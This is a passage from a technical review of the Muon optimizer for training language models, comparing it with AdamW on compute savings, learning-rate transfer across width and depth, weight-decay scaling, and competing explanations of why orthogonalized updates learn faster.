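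A larger batch mainly saves time. NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter model needed about 119,000 steps to train on 3 trillion tokens at the smallest batch size and about 40,000 at the largest. A company with three times as many GPUs could finish in roughly a third of the time, but it would process the same number of tokens and use about as many GPU-hours. Muon saves computation in such a run only if AdamW would have needed more tokens to reach the same loss, and NVIDIA does not estimate how many more.

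Muon reduces arithmetic by nearly the same proportion as it reduces training tokens, because orthogonalization adds little. NVIDIA's researchers used 16 Newton–Schulz steps instead of the usual five. By the formula given earlier, these 16 steps add at most 2.5% to the arithmetic for the experts of the 30-billion-parameter model at the smallest batch size, and less than 1% at the largest.

The saving in time also depends on how quickly each step runs:

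time with Muon / time with AdamW = (tokens with Muon / tokens with AdamW) × (time per token with Muon / time per token with AdamW).

If Muon really needs only 52% of the tokens, a 3% overhead barely matters, since the run still takes 54% as long. Overhead matters more if the speed-up is only 1.1×. With the 2% loss of throughput that NVIDIA measured for Kimi K2, the run would then be about 7% shorter. Wen and colleagues counted tokens because good software can keep the overhead of matrix-based optimizers below 10%, but a 10% overhead would cancel a 1.1× speed-up.

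A direct test would give both optimizers the same amount of time. The blogger lucaslingle does this in *AdamW or Muon?* by training with AdamW for 50,000 steps and choosing the number of Muon steps so that both runs take equally long. Each optimizer completes its own learning-rate schedule, so neither run is compared unfinished. Jordan's comparison at 1.5 billion parameters also measured time, and Muon saved 25% after counting its overhead. Wen and colleagues found a much smaller saving at 1.2 billion parameters, 9% of tokens, but Jordan's team had spent weeks adapting the rest of its training program to Muon.

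## Does a learning rate tuned on a small model carry over to a large one under Muon?

If the spectral condition is correct, a developer can tune Muon's learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one, without the correction for width that muP applies to AdamW. This prediction, the theory's most testable one about Muon, depends on the factor by which the optimizer multiplies each orthogonalized matrix before subtracting it from the weights. Published versions of Muon use different factors, and the best-known large runs do not use the theory's factor.

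### Why width should not matter

Because UVᵀ has a spectral norm of one, the step η · √(fan-out/fan-in) · UVᵀ meets the spectral condition for updates at any width and for any gradient. The errors from Newton–Schulz iteration hardly depend on width.

Suppose the activations entering a layer have an RMS of 1 and η is 0.02. One step then changes the layer's outputs by an RMS of at most 0.02, whether the layer has 256 units or 16,384. In a square layer with a full-rank update, the change is 0.02 for every such input, because UVᵀ only rotates or reflects a vector.

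*Training Deep Learning Models with Norm-Constrained LMOs* (Pethick, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for plain stacks of layers with common nonlinear functions and losses. It shows that the learning rate that lets a single step change the hidden activations as much as possible does not depend on width. The proof does not establish the same for the best rate over a whole training run. Gupta and colleagues likewise derive that Muon with the theory's factor needs no further correction. In their tests on the Llama 2 architecture, the learning rate transferred across widths, and wider models had lower losses.

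The condition also applies to the weights, whose norm after thousands of steps depends on how the updates add up and on weight decay.

### Three factors for the shape of a matrix

For a matrix with A outputs and B inputs, Jordan's original code multiplies UVᵀ by √max(1, A/B), the theory by √(A/B), and Moonshot by 0.2 · √max(A, B). The resulting update, before the learning rate multiplies it, has these spectral norms:

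| Outputs × inputs | Original code | Theory | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 6.4 |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 12.8 |
| 4,096 × 1,024 | 2 | 2 | 12.8 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 1 | 0.5 | 12.8 |

In the 1,024 × 4,096 case, the theory gives a factor of 1/2 and the original code gives 1. The correct factor depends on how well the update aligns with its inputs, because UVᵀ keeps only 1,024 of the 4,096 input directions. An input lying entirely within those 1,024 directions retains its full length, so the factor should be 1/2. An input spread evenly over all 4,096 retains only half its length, so the factor should be 1.

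Pethick and colleagues recommend the original form for the first layer of an image network. The number of pixels is fixed, so this layer may have fewer units than inputs in a narrow trial model but more in the full model. They found this form important for transferring the learning rate from such narrow models.

With the original factor or the theory's, the best learning rate for hidden layers should be the same at every width, but with Moonshot's it should fall as width grows. Moonshot's factor is the original multiplied by 0.2√B, so the spectral norm of the update to a square n×n matrix grows like √n. To keep the size of the step constant, the learning rate must fall like 1/√n. Going from 1,024 units to 4,096 would therefore require halving the learning rate.

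Moonshot designed its factor to carry learning rates over from AdamW to Muon at a single model size. Copying AdamW's best learning rate also gives the correct scaling with width n if that rate falls like 1/√n, as Everett and colleagues derived for updates that do not align with their inputs. If it falls like 1/n, as muP predicts, copying it makes Muon's steps too small in wide models, because their spectral norm halves each time the width quadruples.

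### Moonshot's own learning rates

Liu and colleagues list the settings for the five dense models in their scaling experiment, which makes it possible to calculate the size of Muon's steps. The last column gives the spectral norm of one step for a square matrix, 0.2√n · η:

| Width | Layers | Sequences per batch | Tokens (billions) | Learning rate | Norm of one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 12 | 96 | 8.92 | 0.0009503 | 0.00745 |
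| 1,792 | 14 | 128 | 14.04 | 0.0009143 | 0.00774 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 160 | 20.76 | 0.0008825 | 0.00799 |
| 2,304 | 18 | 192 | 28.54 | 0.0008561 | 0.00822 |
| 2,560 | 20 | 256 | 38.91 | 0.0008305 | 0.00840 |

The learning rate falls by 13% from the narrowest model to the widest. It would have had to fall by 23%, to 0.00074, to keep the norm constant, so the norm rises by about 13%. The muP rule for AdamW would have lowered the rate by 40%.

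These models do not follow the spectral condition exactly, but that does not show the condition is wrong. The widest model has only 1.67 times as many units per layer as the narrowest, and it also has more layers, larger batches and over four times as much training data. Under the square-root rule that NVIDIA's researchers used, the larger batch size alone would raise the learning rate by 63%, while longer training often needs a lower rate. The rates in the table therefore reflect several effects, and they are the rates that suited AdamW, not Muon.

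### Essential AI's shrinking search

In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, Essential AI isolated the effect of width by training 34-layer models that differed only in width, from 256 units (70 million parameters) to 2,560 units (3.7 billion parameters). Each model trained for 20,000 steps with batches of about 8 million tokens.

The researchers expected two kinds of error. The best setting at width n should differ from its infinite-width value by an amount proportional to 1/n, and a search over a grid of settings can miss an optimum that lies between the grid points. Their telescoping search deals with both errors by repeating a smaller, finer search each time the width doubles:

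1. Train the narrowest model with every combination on a full grid of settings.
2. Double the width, which makes each run about four times as expensive.
3. Search a quarter as many combinations, spaced more closely around the previous best one.
4. Repeat until the model is wide enough, then copy the best settings to the final model.

Each round takes about the same amount of compute, so the total compute for the search grows only with the logarithm of the width. Essential AI tuned the learning rate and weight decay, starting with an 8×8 grid. By the last round, neighbouring values differed by only 13% to 17%. The full grid on the largest model would have taken 64 runs of 12,800 TPU-hours each, or about 820,000 in total.

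The best settings stayed close together as the width increased. At the two largest widths in the search, varying the settings within the small remaining grid made no statistically significant difference, which suggests the search could have stopped earlier. The final model reached a training loss of 1.61, lower than that of any narrower model.

Essential AI concluded that muP works with Muon, but it applied AdamW's 1/fan-in rule to the hidden layers, on top of Moonshot's 0.2√n, instead of using the theory's factor. The spectral norm of a step therefore falls as 1/√n, or by a factor of 3.2 between the narrowest and widest models. According to the theory, the best base learning rate should have risen by the same factor to compensate, but Essential AI saw no shift. Its good final result is less surprising, since retuning at every stage can correct for an imperfect rule.

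### Scion and the outer layers

Pethick and colleagues built Scion, an optimizer that extends the norm-based approach to the whole network, including the layers that Muon leaves to AdamW. In their language-model tests, Scion used orthogonalized updates scaled by the theory's factor in the hidden layers, and scaled sign updates in the outer layers.

Scion also limits the size of the weights. Each step replaces W by

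(1 − γ)W + γT,

where γ is the step size and T is the downhill step of a fixed norm ρ. If W and T both have norm at most ρ, so does their weighted average, and the weights never exceed the limit. A variant called Unconstrained Scion adds γT without shrinking W. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) addresses the same problem for Muon, aiming to maintain the spectral conditions throughout training.

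Pethick and colleagues compared these optimizers on GPT-style models of increasing width, with 64 million to 1 billion parameters. The best step size stayed the same across widths for both versions of Scion but changed for Adam and for Muon with AdamW in its outer layers. Scion's best step size also transferred in an image classifier.

The learning rate also transferred across width in a version of Scion that used suitably scaled sign updates in every layer. Transfer therefore does not require orthogonalization, and can result from limiting the updates in another norm that accounts for width.

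The practical benefit is that tuning a small model may be enough. With Muon tuned directly on the largest model in the width comparison, the losses were almost equal, 2.988 for Muon and 2.984 for Unconstrained Scion. Pethick and colleagues then used the best configuration from a 124-million-parameter model to train one with 3 billion parameters, a width of 2,560 and 36 layers:

| Optimizer | Validation loss at 3 billion parameters |
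|---|---|
| Adam | 3.024 |
| Muon | 2.909 |
| Scion | 2.890 |
| Unconstrained Scion | 2.882 |

The gap between Muon and Unconstrained Scion is 0.027 here, nearly seven times as large as when Muon's settings were tuned at full size. Part of Scion's lead may come from its settings transferring better, though the larger model was also deeper.

### Testing the factors against each other

Shikai Qiu and colleagues at New York University made the most direct comparison of scaling rules in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They trained three-block Transformers on 100 million tokens at widths from 128 to 4,096, without weight decay. With the theory's scaling factor, Muon's best learning rate transferred almost perfectly across widths. It also transferred well when AdamW trained the outer layers under its own muP rules, so the drift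 that Pethick and colleagues saw in Muon may have come from unscaled AdamW layers.

Qiu and colleagues also tried Moonshot's factor with a constant learning rate, Moonshot's factor with a learning rate proportional to 1/fan-in, and the 1/fan-in rule alone. The best learning rate shifted with width in all three cases. They attribute the 1/fan-in rule alone to Essential AI, but Essential AI's published update also includes Moonshot's factor, so the combined rule matches it more closely. The two groups' results still conflict. Essential AI trained for far longer and tuned weight decay alongside the learning rate, and either difference could explain the conflict.

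The feed-forward matrices in this test were square, so the original factor and the theoretical factor were identical in the hidden layers. The experiment therefore supports the theory's scaling with width but does not show which factor is better for a matrix with fewer outputs than inputs.

Learning rates transferred less well under some optimizers related to Muon. AdaMuon applies Adam to Muon's orthogonalized updates, which holds the RMS size of the entries constant instead of the spectral norm. The spectral norm then depends on the update's stable rank. If a 4,096×4,096 update has an RMS size of 1, its spectral norm is 4,096 at a stable rank of 1, but only 128 at a stable rank of 1,024. Qiu and colleagues found that the stable rank was low at first and later grew with width, so a learning rate that suited early training was too small for the rest of the run. Dividing each update by its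 measured spectral norm largely solved this, and required only two matrix–vector multiplications per layer at each step.

### Whether Muon's advantage survives in larger models

In the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, Muon's speed-up fell to 1.1×, perhaps partly because the settings transferred poorly. Qiu and colleagues used similar architectures, with widths from 512 to 1,536, and tuned each optimizer extensively on a 190-million-parameter model. For larger models, they then set the learning rates using muP and scaled weight decay in proportion to 1/width.

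With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all kept a speed-up of about 1.4× over AdamW on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the learning rate and weight decay were held constant as the models grew, the speed-up shrank rapidly. Adjusting only one of the two also gave worse results. Scaling both as 1/width, which works for AdamW, left Muon with a speed-up below 1.1× on the largest model.

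The AdamW baseline also used muP and scaled weight decay, so the comparison did not favour Muon by leaving AdamW's settings unadjusted. Halving or doubling the learning rate or weight decay did not improve any optimizer's loss by more than the noise between identical runs. That noise was about 0.1% of the loss, equivalent to about a 2% change in compute.

These results strengthen the case that mistuning caused part of the earlier decline. But the width only tripled, so they don't show that the speed-up stays constant at much larger sizes. The best learning rate also fell slowly as models grew, and Qiu and colleagues warn that their rule may fail beyond this range.

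The 1.4× speed-up leaves out the optimizer's arithmetic, which matters more than usual here because the batches had only 131,072 tokens. By the earlier formula, five Newton–Schulz steps would add at most 6% to the computation at a width of 1,536, lowering the speed-up to about 1.3×. However, Qiu and colleagues expect Muon's advantage to grow with larger batches.

### Weight decay needs its own rule

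Qiu and colleagues trained larger models on proportionally more data and found that ηλ, the fraction by which weight decay shrinks the weights at each step, should fall roughly like 1/width. AdamW does this automatically under muP, since the learning rate η falls like 1/width and the weight decay coefficient λ stays constant. Muon's η stays constant under the theory's rule, so λ must fall instead. If a developer using Muon widens a model tenfold and leaves λ at 0.1, the decay at each step is ten times as strong as 1/width scaling would make it.

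This seems to contradict Kosson and colleagues, who found that networks of different widths behave alike when ηλ stays the same. The length of training may explain the difference. Qiu and colleagues trained wider models for more steps, so weaker decay at each step kept the total decay from growing as quickly. When they varied model size within a fixed compute budget, a constant ηλ worked best. They consider the reason for the 1/width rule an open question.

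### Depth, batch size and experts

The 1/L factor on each residual block's output also shrinks the gradients inside the blocks. Smaller gradients do not change the size of Muon's steps, so its learning rate needs no further correction for depth. Qiu and colleagues tested this on models with 3 to 192 layers and a width of 128, reusing the shallowest model's learning rate for the deeper ones. The 1/L rule gave consistently lower losses than leaving the blocks unscaled.

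Zheng and colleagues tested their depth rules on a combination of Muon and AdamW. With the 1/L rule, the best learning rate transferred approximately across width and depth. With the 1/√L rule for single-matrix blocks, it failed to transfer across depth, as their theory predicts for Transformers. They used no weight decay, so the tests do not show how the depth rule interacts with it.

Batch size and the amount of data, which the spectral condition treats as fixed, also complicate the transfer. In *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm*, Filatov, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for a quantity that stays constant as the model and dataset grow together. They trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on up to 138 billion tokens, in over 2,000 runs with Scion and Adam. The best combination of learning rate and batch size always gave the output layer the same operator norm, which is the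 largest factor by which the layer can enlarge its input. Settings that give a different norm can therefore be ruled out, but the norm isn't enough to identify the best setting, because several combinations reach it and only one has the lowest loss.

Learning-rate transfer is less well tested in mixture-of-experts models. The experiments by Essential AI, Pethick and colleagues, and Qiu and colleagues all used dense models, while most of the largest known Muon runs trained mixture-of-experts models. The choice of scaling factor makes a difference in these models. Kimi K2, for example, has a width of 7,168, and its expert matrices have a short side of 2,048. Under the theory's factor, the update's spectral norm is 1.87 for a matrix leading out of an expert and 0.53 for one leading in, a ratio of 3.5. Under Moonshot's factor, the spectral norm is about 17 for both.

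### What large runs use

Large-scale training has relied more on matching AdamW than on the theory. For both Moonlight and K2, Moonshot scaled Muon's updates to match the RMS size of AdamW's. The largest model in these tests to use the theory's factor in all its hidden layers was the 3-billion-parameter Scion model. Essential AI's slightly larger model combined Moonshot's factor with muP's rule for AdamW.

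A rule for width alone would not have been enough to set K2's learning rate. If Moonshot had started from the rate for its 1.5-billion-parameter dense model and kept the spectral norm of each step constant, the rate at K2's width would have been about 0.0005. Moonshot used 0.0002, even though K2's batches were 32 times as large and the square-root rule gives a higher rate for larger batches. K2 also trained on about 400 times as much data and used a different architecture, and none of the transfer experiments changed all of these at once on a similar scale.

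## Why does Muon work, and is the spectral-norm explanation correct?

The experiments on learning-rate transfer support what the theory says about width. They do not show why Muon needs fewer tokens than AdamW, since suitably scaled sign updates also transfer. Researchers have proposed several explanations for the difference in speed, and each leads to a different prediction:

| Explanation | Why Muon learns faster | Prediction |
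|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | UVᵀ is the steepest-descent step under the norm that suits a linear layer | Updates with unequal singular values do worse |
| Rare directions | Equal singular values speed up the learning of things that seldom occur in the data | The advantage grows as the data become more uneven |
| Curvature | Muon moves less in directions where the loss curves sharply | Muon's updates meet less curvature than Adam's updates of the same size |
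| Step size | One learning rate suits Muon's updates throughout training | Even random singular values work if none is too large |

### What convergence proofs show

Several groups have proved that Muon converges, including Li and Hong in 2025. A typical proof assumes that the error in the linear estimate of the loss is never more than κ/2 times the squared spectral norm of the step, for some sharpness κ. The step −ηUVᵀ then lowers the loss by at least η times the nuclear norm of the gradient, minus κη²/2. These decreases cannot add up to more than the gap between the initial loss and the minimum loss. Over K steps, the average nuclear norm of the gradient is therefore at most

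(initial loss − minimum loss)/(ηK) + κη/2.

If η is proportional to 1/√K, both terms shrink like 1/√K, so a long enough run must reach a point where the gradient is small. Random batches add a noise term.

This guarantee does not explain an advantage over AdamW, because the same argument works for other norms, each with its own sharpness. In true steepest descent, one step lowers the loss by at least the squared dual norm of the gradient divided by twice the sharpness. For the earlier example gradient, with singular values 3 and 1, the guaranteed decrease is 16/(2κ) under the spectral norm and 10/(2κ′) under the Frobenius norm, where κ′ is the Frobenius sharpness. The spectral step has the better guarantee only if κ is less than 1.6 times κ′. For a 2×2 matrix, κ can be anywhere from one to two times κ′, so which step has the better guarantee depends on the curvature of the loss, which the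 proof takes as given.

The guarantees also cover updates that nobody would derive from a norm. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) proved convergence for an optimizer that keeps the singular vectors U and V but replaces the singular values with random positive numbers. The proofs also don't reflect every practical benefit. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) obtains the same convergence rate with and without weight decay, although Muon needs weight decay in long runs.

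Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Spectral Allocation* that the spectral-norm view explains Muon's stability and learning-rate transfer but not its speed.

### Rare directions

Jordan's team suggested a different reason in their write-up of Muon. They had noticed that a few directions dominate the updates of Adam and of SGD with momentum. Orthogonalization enlarges the other directions, which may matter for learning even though they are weak in the gradient.

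*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a solvable model of this idea. A single weight matrix must learn K facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The matrix turns a vector for each question into a score for every possible answer. The question vectors are perpendicular to one another, and so are the answer vectors. Fact j makes up a fraction pⱼ of the training data.

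The gradient has a term for each fact, weighted by the fact's frequency pⱼ, so rarer facts produce smaller singular values. Under gradient descent, the loss on fact j after t steps is about 1/(pⱼt), so a fact that is 1,000 times rarer than another takes 1,000 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Muon makes the singular values of the update equal, so the loss on every fact falls at the same exponential rate, roughly as e^(−t).

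Muon still reduces the loss faster than gradient descent when some training answers are wrong and the frequencies of the facts follow a power law. If the i-th group of facts has a frequency proportional to 1/i², quadrupling the number of steps cuts the removable part of the loss by a factor of about 16 under Muon and at most about 2 under gradient descent, ignoring logarithmic factors.

These theorems compare Muon with gradient descent, not AdamW, and leave out momentum. The argument about Adam is less direct. Sign descent, which is Adam without its averages, could match Muon if each weight stored a single fact. But a weight usually stores a mixture of facts, and the common ones tend to determine the sign of its gradient. Muon does not depend on the coordinates used to write the weights, because it takes its directions from the gradient matrix.

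Moonshot's evidence for this explanation is that Muon spread the singular values of Moonlight's weights more evenly than AdamW did. Liu and colleagues measured this with singular-value entropy. Dividing each squared singular value by the sum of all of them gives shares q₁ to qₙ, and the entropy is

−(q₁ log q₁ + … + qₙ log qₙ)/log n.

The entropy is 1 if all the singular values are equal and 0 if only one is nonzero. For example, singular values of 3 and 1 have squares that make up 0.9 and 0.1 of the total, which gives an entropy of 0.47. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the difference in entropy between the optimizers was greatest in the router weights, which choose the experts for each token. However, updates with nearly equal singular values would tend to make the weights' singular values more equal whether or not this helped the model, and the comparison does not show that higher entropy lowers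 the loss.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more directly in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* by training models on artificial text with three levels of imbalance between common and rare items. The gap between Muon and Adam widened with greater imbalance, as the explanation predicts, but they measured this gap in the curvature along the updates, not in the speed of learning.

The weakest directions probably contribute little, since Magakyan and colleagues could drop the weakest half of them with little harm, but not the weakest three quarters. Shumaylov and colleagues found that the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio was highest in the middle of the spectrum. Muon's advantage may therefore come mainly from directions of medium strength.

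### Curvature along the updates

Muon's update is Shampoo's without accumulation. Shampoo gets its information about the shape of the loss from many past gradients, but Muon has only the momentum, so it may not share Shampoo's ability to adapt to curvature. Lau and colleagues, quoted by Wu and colleagues, argue that setting all the singular values to one "effectively removes all curvature information". Even if Muon doesn't measure curvature, its updates could still encounter less of it than Adam's do.

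Wang and colleagues tested this with a second-order estimate of one step's effect. If Z is the matrix that the optimizer subtracts from the weights, the loss falls by about

⟨G, Z⟩ − ½⟨Z, H[Z]⟩,

where H contains the second derivatives of the loss. They trained a GPT-style model with 124 million parameters using each optimizer at its best learning rate, and compared the two runs at points with equal validation loss. The first term was similar for both, and so was the Frobenius norm of the steps. But for steps of equal Frobenius norm, the curvature term was on average 1.76 times as large for Adam as for Muon. For example, if the first term were 1 and Adam's curvature penalty were 0.5, Adam would lower the loss by 0.5 and Muon by about 0.72.

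The comparison leaves the cause uncertain because each optimizer had followed its own training path. Muon's updates may point in better directions, or Muon may have led the network to a region where the loss is less curved. Wu and colleagues also object that the test measured curvature on the same batch that produced the gradient, and that a single total hides differences between directions.

In their own experiment, they decomposed the momentum of all 72 weight matrices in a GPT-2-style model at several points in training. They then moved every matrix along its strongest singular direction alone, then its second strongest alone, and so on, and estimated which step size lowered the loss most on a batch not used to compute the gradient. The best step size was about equal to the learning rate in use for the strongest direction, and several times larger for most of the others.

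On this account, SGD is slow because it takes its largest steps in the direction where steps most need to be small. Adam partly corrects this, and Muon corrects it further by making the steps equal in all directions. But equal steps are still too small in most directions, so an optimizer that takes larger steps than Muon in all directions but the strongest should outperform it.

Wu and colleagues built such an optimizer, SAMuon, and compared it with Scion's version of Muon on models from 124 million to 1 billion parameters. SAMuon reached the same loss with 13.3% to 24.0% fewer tokens. A simpler version, which multiplies every direction except the strongest by the same factor, saved 13.3% to 22.1%. This is good evidence for the account because the measurements came first and led to a change that worked, but so far it comes only from the team that designed the optimizer.

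In *Spectral Equalization Minimizes Total Training Energy*, Hong gives another argument for balance. In a simplified quadratic model, the error splits into independent components, each of which shrinks by its own factor ρ at every step. A component's squared error, summed over all steps, is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²), which grows rapidly as ρ approaches 1. For two equally weighted components with factors 0.5 and 0.9, the total is 1.33 + 5.26 = 6.6. If both factors are 0.7, the same average, the total is 3.9.

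Muon equalizes these factors only to the extent that its singular directions align with the curvature directions. Hong tested the idea on three small networks that classify handwritten digits. Muon spread the total error most evenly across components in every hidden layer he monitored, but it had the lowest total error in only two of the three. These tests are too small to show that the same mechanism operates in language models.

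A third line of work concerns the edge of stability. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, gradient descent diverges if the learning rate η exceeds 2/h. In neural network training with gradient descent, the curvature often rises until it is close to 2/η. The loss then fluctuates from step to step but still falls over longer periods. In one dimension, a step exactly at this edge reverses the previous step and leaves the loss unchanged.

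Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, found that these two signs do not always occur together under Muon without momentum. In language models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters, training reached a point where an average step left the loss about the same, yet successive updates were far from opposite. The paper does not claim to explain this. In one of its experiments, raising the learning rate partway through training could increase the loss at first and still lower it by the end. This matters for the curvature account because it means that a larger decrease in one step, which Wang and colleagues measured, is not enough to show that an optimizer will do better over a whole run.

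### Changing the exponent

If Muon works because it makes the update's singular values equal, then making them less equal should worsen its performance. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces UVᵀ with UΣᵖVᵀ, which raises every singular value to the power p. Setting p = 1 leaves the singular values unchanged, and p = 0 gives Muon. With p = 1/2, singular values of 9 and 1 become 3 and 1.

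They applied this change both to ordinary momentum and to Adam's update, in a 124-million-parameter model without weight decay or special controls on attention scores. They tuned the learning rate separately for each combination. These are the lowest validation losses:

| Exponent p | Applied to momentum | Applied to Adam's update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.092 | 2.871 |
| 1/2 | 2.895 | 2.870 |
| 1/4 | 2.876 | 2.872 |
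| 0 | 2.887 (Muon) | 2.879 |

Compressing the singular values greatly improved momentum, but an exponent of 1/4 gave a slightly lower loss than Muon, which flattens them completely. Plain Adam also gave a slightly lower loss than Muon. Compressing Adam's update made almost no difference, probably because Adam already limits the size of each entry.

The small differences in the table are not conclusive. Adam's loss was 2.889, 2.871 and 2.882 at learning rates of 0.003, 0.004 and 0.006, an irregularity of about 0.01, which is as large as the gap between Muon and the other optimizers. The lack of weight decay may also have put Muon at a disadvantage. But Muon's loss stayed between 2.887 and 2.891 as the learning rate more than tripled, so it was much easier to tune than Adam in this experiment.

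A theory based on norms cannot determine which exponent should work best. *Muon^p* (2026) points out that UΣᵖVᵀ is also a steepest-descent direction, under the Schatten norm with q = 1 + 1/p. This norm raises the singular values to the power q, adds them up and takes the q-th root. It is the Frobenius norm when p = 1 and approaches the spectral norm as p goes to 0. For p = 1/4, q is 5. Every entry in the table's momentum column is therefore a steepest-descent direction under some norm, and the theoretical case for p = 0 rests on Bernstein and Newhouse's separate argument for the spectral norm.

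*An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* varies both the norm for each layer and how those norms are combined into one. It finds Muon sensitive to the learning rate, which Qi and colleagues' experiment did not, and reports that a variant called MuonMax is considerably more robust. So how the step is divided among layers may also affect how well Muon works.

Even small departures from a flat spectrum have given conflicting results. *HTMuon* (2026) reports that exact orthogonalization did worse than the uneven Newton–Schulz approximation, and suggests that the approximation helps by giving less weight to noisy directions. Huang found that exact orthogonalization did no worse, and Amsel and colleagues lowered the loss by making the approximation more accurate.

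### Inverted and random singular values

Shumaylov and colleagues went further by making the exponent negative, which gives the weakest directions the largest steps. They call this family of updates Freon. In their tests on GPT-2, Freon closely matched Muon at an exponent of about −1/3. The best exponents generally lay between −1 and 0 but varied considerably between batches.

Steepest descent under a norm that depends only on singular values can't produce an update that takes smaller steps in stronger directions. For a gradient with singular values 3 and 1, the exponent −1/3 gives an update with singular values 0.69 and 1, for a first-order gain of 3 · 0.69 + 1 · 1 = 3.08. Swapping the update's two values raises the gain to 3.69 without changing its norm, so steepest descent would never produce the original update. SAMuon's update also takes a smaller step in the strongest direction than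 in the others, so this theory doesn't cover it either.

Kaon, the team's other optimizer, makes the singular values nearly random. It resembles Newton–Schulz iteration but uses the polynomial 4.1x(1 − x²)², which is chaotic, meaning tiny differences in the input quickly become large. After five steps and a final rescaling, starting values of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 become 0.13, 0.35 and 0.02. Kaon nevertheless closely matched Muon on GPT-2-style models.

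This result is weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears. If the random values do not depend on how strong a direction is, every direction receives the same step on average, as in Muon. Kaon shows that the singular values need not be equal at each step, which agrees with Huang's evidence that training tolerates inaccurate orthogonalization. Freon is a stronger challenge because it systematically favours weak directions.

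Limiting the strongest directions is not sufficient either. Shumaylov and colleagues also tested SGD with the largest singular values, up to 10% of the total, set to zero. This performed better than standard SGD but still worse than Muon.

Shumaylov and colleagues attribute Muon's success to step size instead. In a simple regression model, they calculated the best possible learning rate at every step. With these ideal rates, ordinary gradient descent beat the Muon-like update, but its ideal rate jumped up and down so much that no practical schedule could follow it. The ideal rate for the Muon-like update stayed almost constant. This fits Qi and colleagues' experiment, in which Muon tolerated different learning rates. But the regression model did not describe GPT-2 well, and Shumaylov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can explain results afterwards but not predict them.

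The ablations also give conflicting evidence about which way to depart from Muon. Qi and colleagues did slightly better by leaving the strong directions a little stronger, while Freon and SAMuon make them weaker than the rest. One possible reason is that an exponent changes every direction. A negative exponent restrains the strongest directions but gives the largest steps to the weakest, which are mostly noise. A positive exponent does the reverse. SAMuon can restrain a few strong directions without giving the weakest ones the largest steps, and it is the only one of these methods with a clear reported gain over Muon.

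### The norm of the weights

The spectral condition applies to the weights as well as the updates, but orthogonalization controls only the updates. Weight decay limits the weights indirectly. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, proved that Muon with weight decay coefficient λ implicitly solves the problem of minimizing the loss while keeping the spectral norm of each weight matrix at or below 1/λ.

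The bound is the earlier limit on weight growth, applied to updates of norm one. If the weights start above it, each step multiplies the excess by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, the excess halves about every 350 steps. The proof also shows that, with a suitably decreasing learning rate, training approaches points that satisfy the standard necessary conditions for a solution of the constrained problem.

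Other optimizers with bounded updates and weight decay also limit the weights, but in different norms. AdamW limits the largest entry, which allows an n×n matrix whose entries all equal 1/λ, even though its spectral norm is n/λ. Muon limits the spectral norm, which is the norm used in the spectral condition. For square layers, this limit does not grow with width if λ is constant and each update has spectral norm one.

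In practice, one of these assumptions often fails. Moonshot's scaling factor makes the limit grow like √n. Qiu and colleagues' rule scales λ as 1/width, so the limit grows in proportion to width. For example, if λ is 0.1 at a width of 1,000, quadrupling the width raises the limit from 10 to 40. Weight decay still prevents unlimited growth in these cases, but it no longer guarantees the upper bound in the spectral condition.

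*MuonGS* (2026) gives an extreme example of how the spectral norm can grow without weight decay. The loss is e raised to the sum of the diagonal entries of the weight matrix W, which starts at −b times the identity. The gradient is always a positive multiple of the identity, so each step subtracts η from every diagonal entry, and after t steps the spectral norm is b + ηt. Real networks can also reach large norms. *Musec* (2026) reports spectral norms of 300 to 400 when training a medium-sized GPT-style model at the high learning rate of 0.2.

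*Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause of this growth in a 500-million-parameter model by splitting the squared spectral norm into two factors. One is the squared length of the matrix's longest row, where each row holds the incoming weights of one unit. The other measures how much the rows overlap in direction. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the factors are 5 and 1.8, and their product, 9, is the squared spectral norm.

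During training, the longest row grew together with the spectral norm, while the overlap rose only briefly at the start. When the researchers fixed each row's length at its initial value, the spectral norm no longer grew steadily. They then designed Muown, which controls the row lengths separately and applies Muon to the rows' directions. It reached a lower loss than Muon and AdamW on models from 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters and was less sensitive to the learning rate and weight decay.

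Lion and colleagues say that growth without decay violates the spectral condition. This is true if wider models also train for more steps, as they usually do. With a fixed number of steps and the same learning rate, however, Muon can add at most the same amount to the spectral norm at every width, and the condition allows any constant factor.

Large norms may matter mainly because they make each step smaller relative to the weights. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) tested this on a model with 162 million parameters. Using weight decay only early in training lowered the final loss by 0.0171. The researchers then held the Frobenius norm of every weight matrix constant and reproduced only the relative step sizes from the two original runs. The step sizes from the run with early decay still gave a lower loss, by 0.0221 to 0.0233. In this experiment, decay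 helped by changing the relative size of each update, and it did not need to keep the weights small to do so.

The norm of the weights may also affect learning-rate transfer. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* found that Muon's best learning rate still drifted noticeably with width under muP. Constraining both the updates and the weights kept the best learning rate stable across widths and lowered the loss.

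### Predictions and redescriptions

The spectral condition predicts that, with the right scaling factor, Muon's best learning rate should not depend on width. This prediction could have failed, but it has mostly held in experiments that change only width. The condition also included a limit on the weights in 2023, before Muon existed. Muown and the spectral-sphere optimizer support that requirement, though neither shows that the spectral norm is the only quantity worth controlling.

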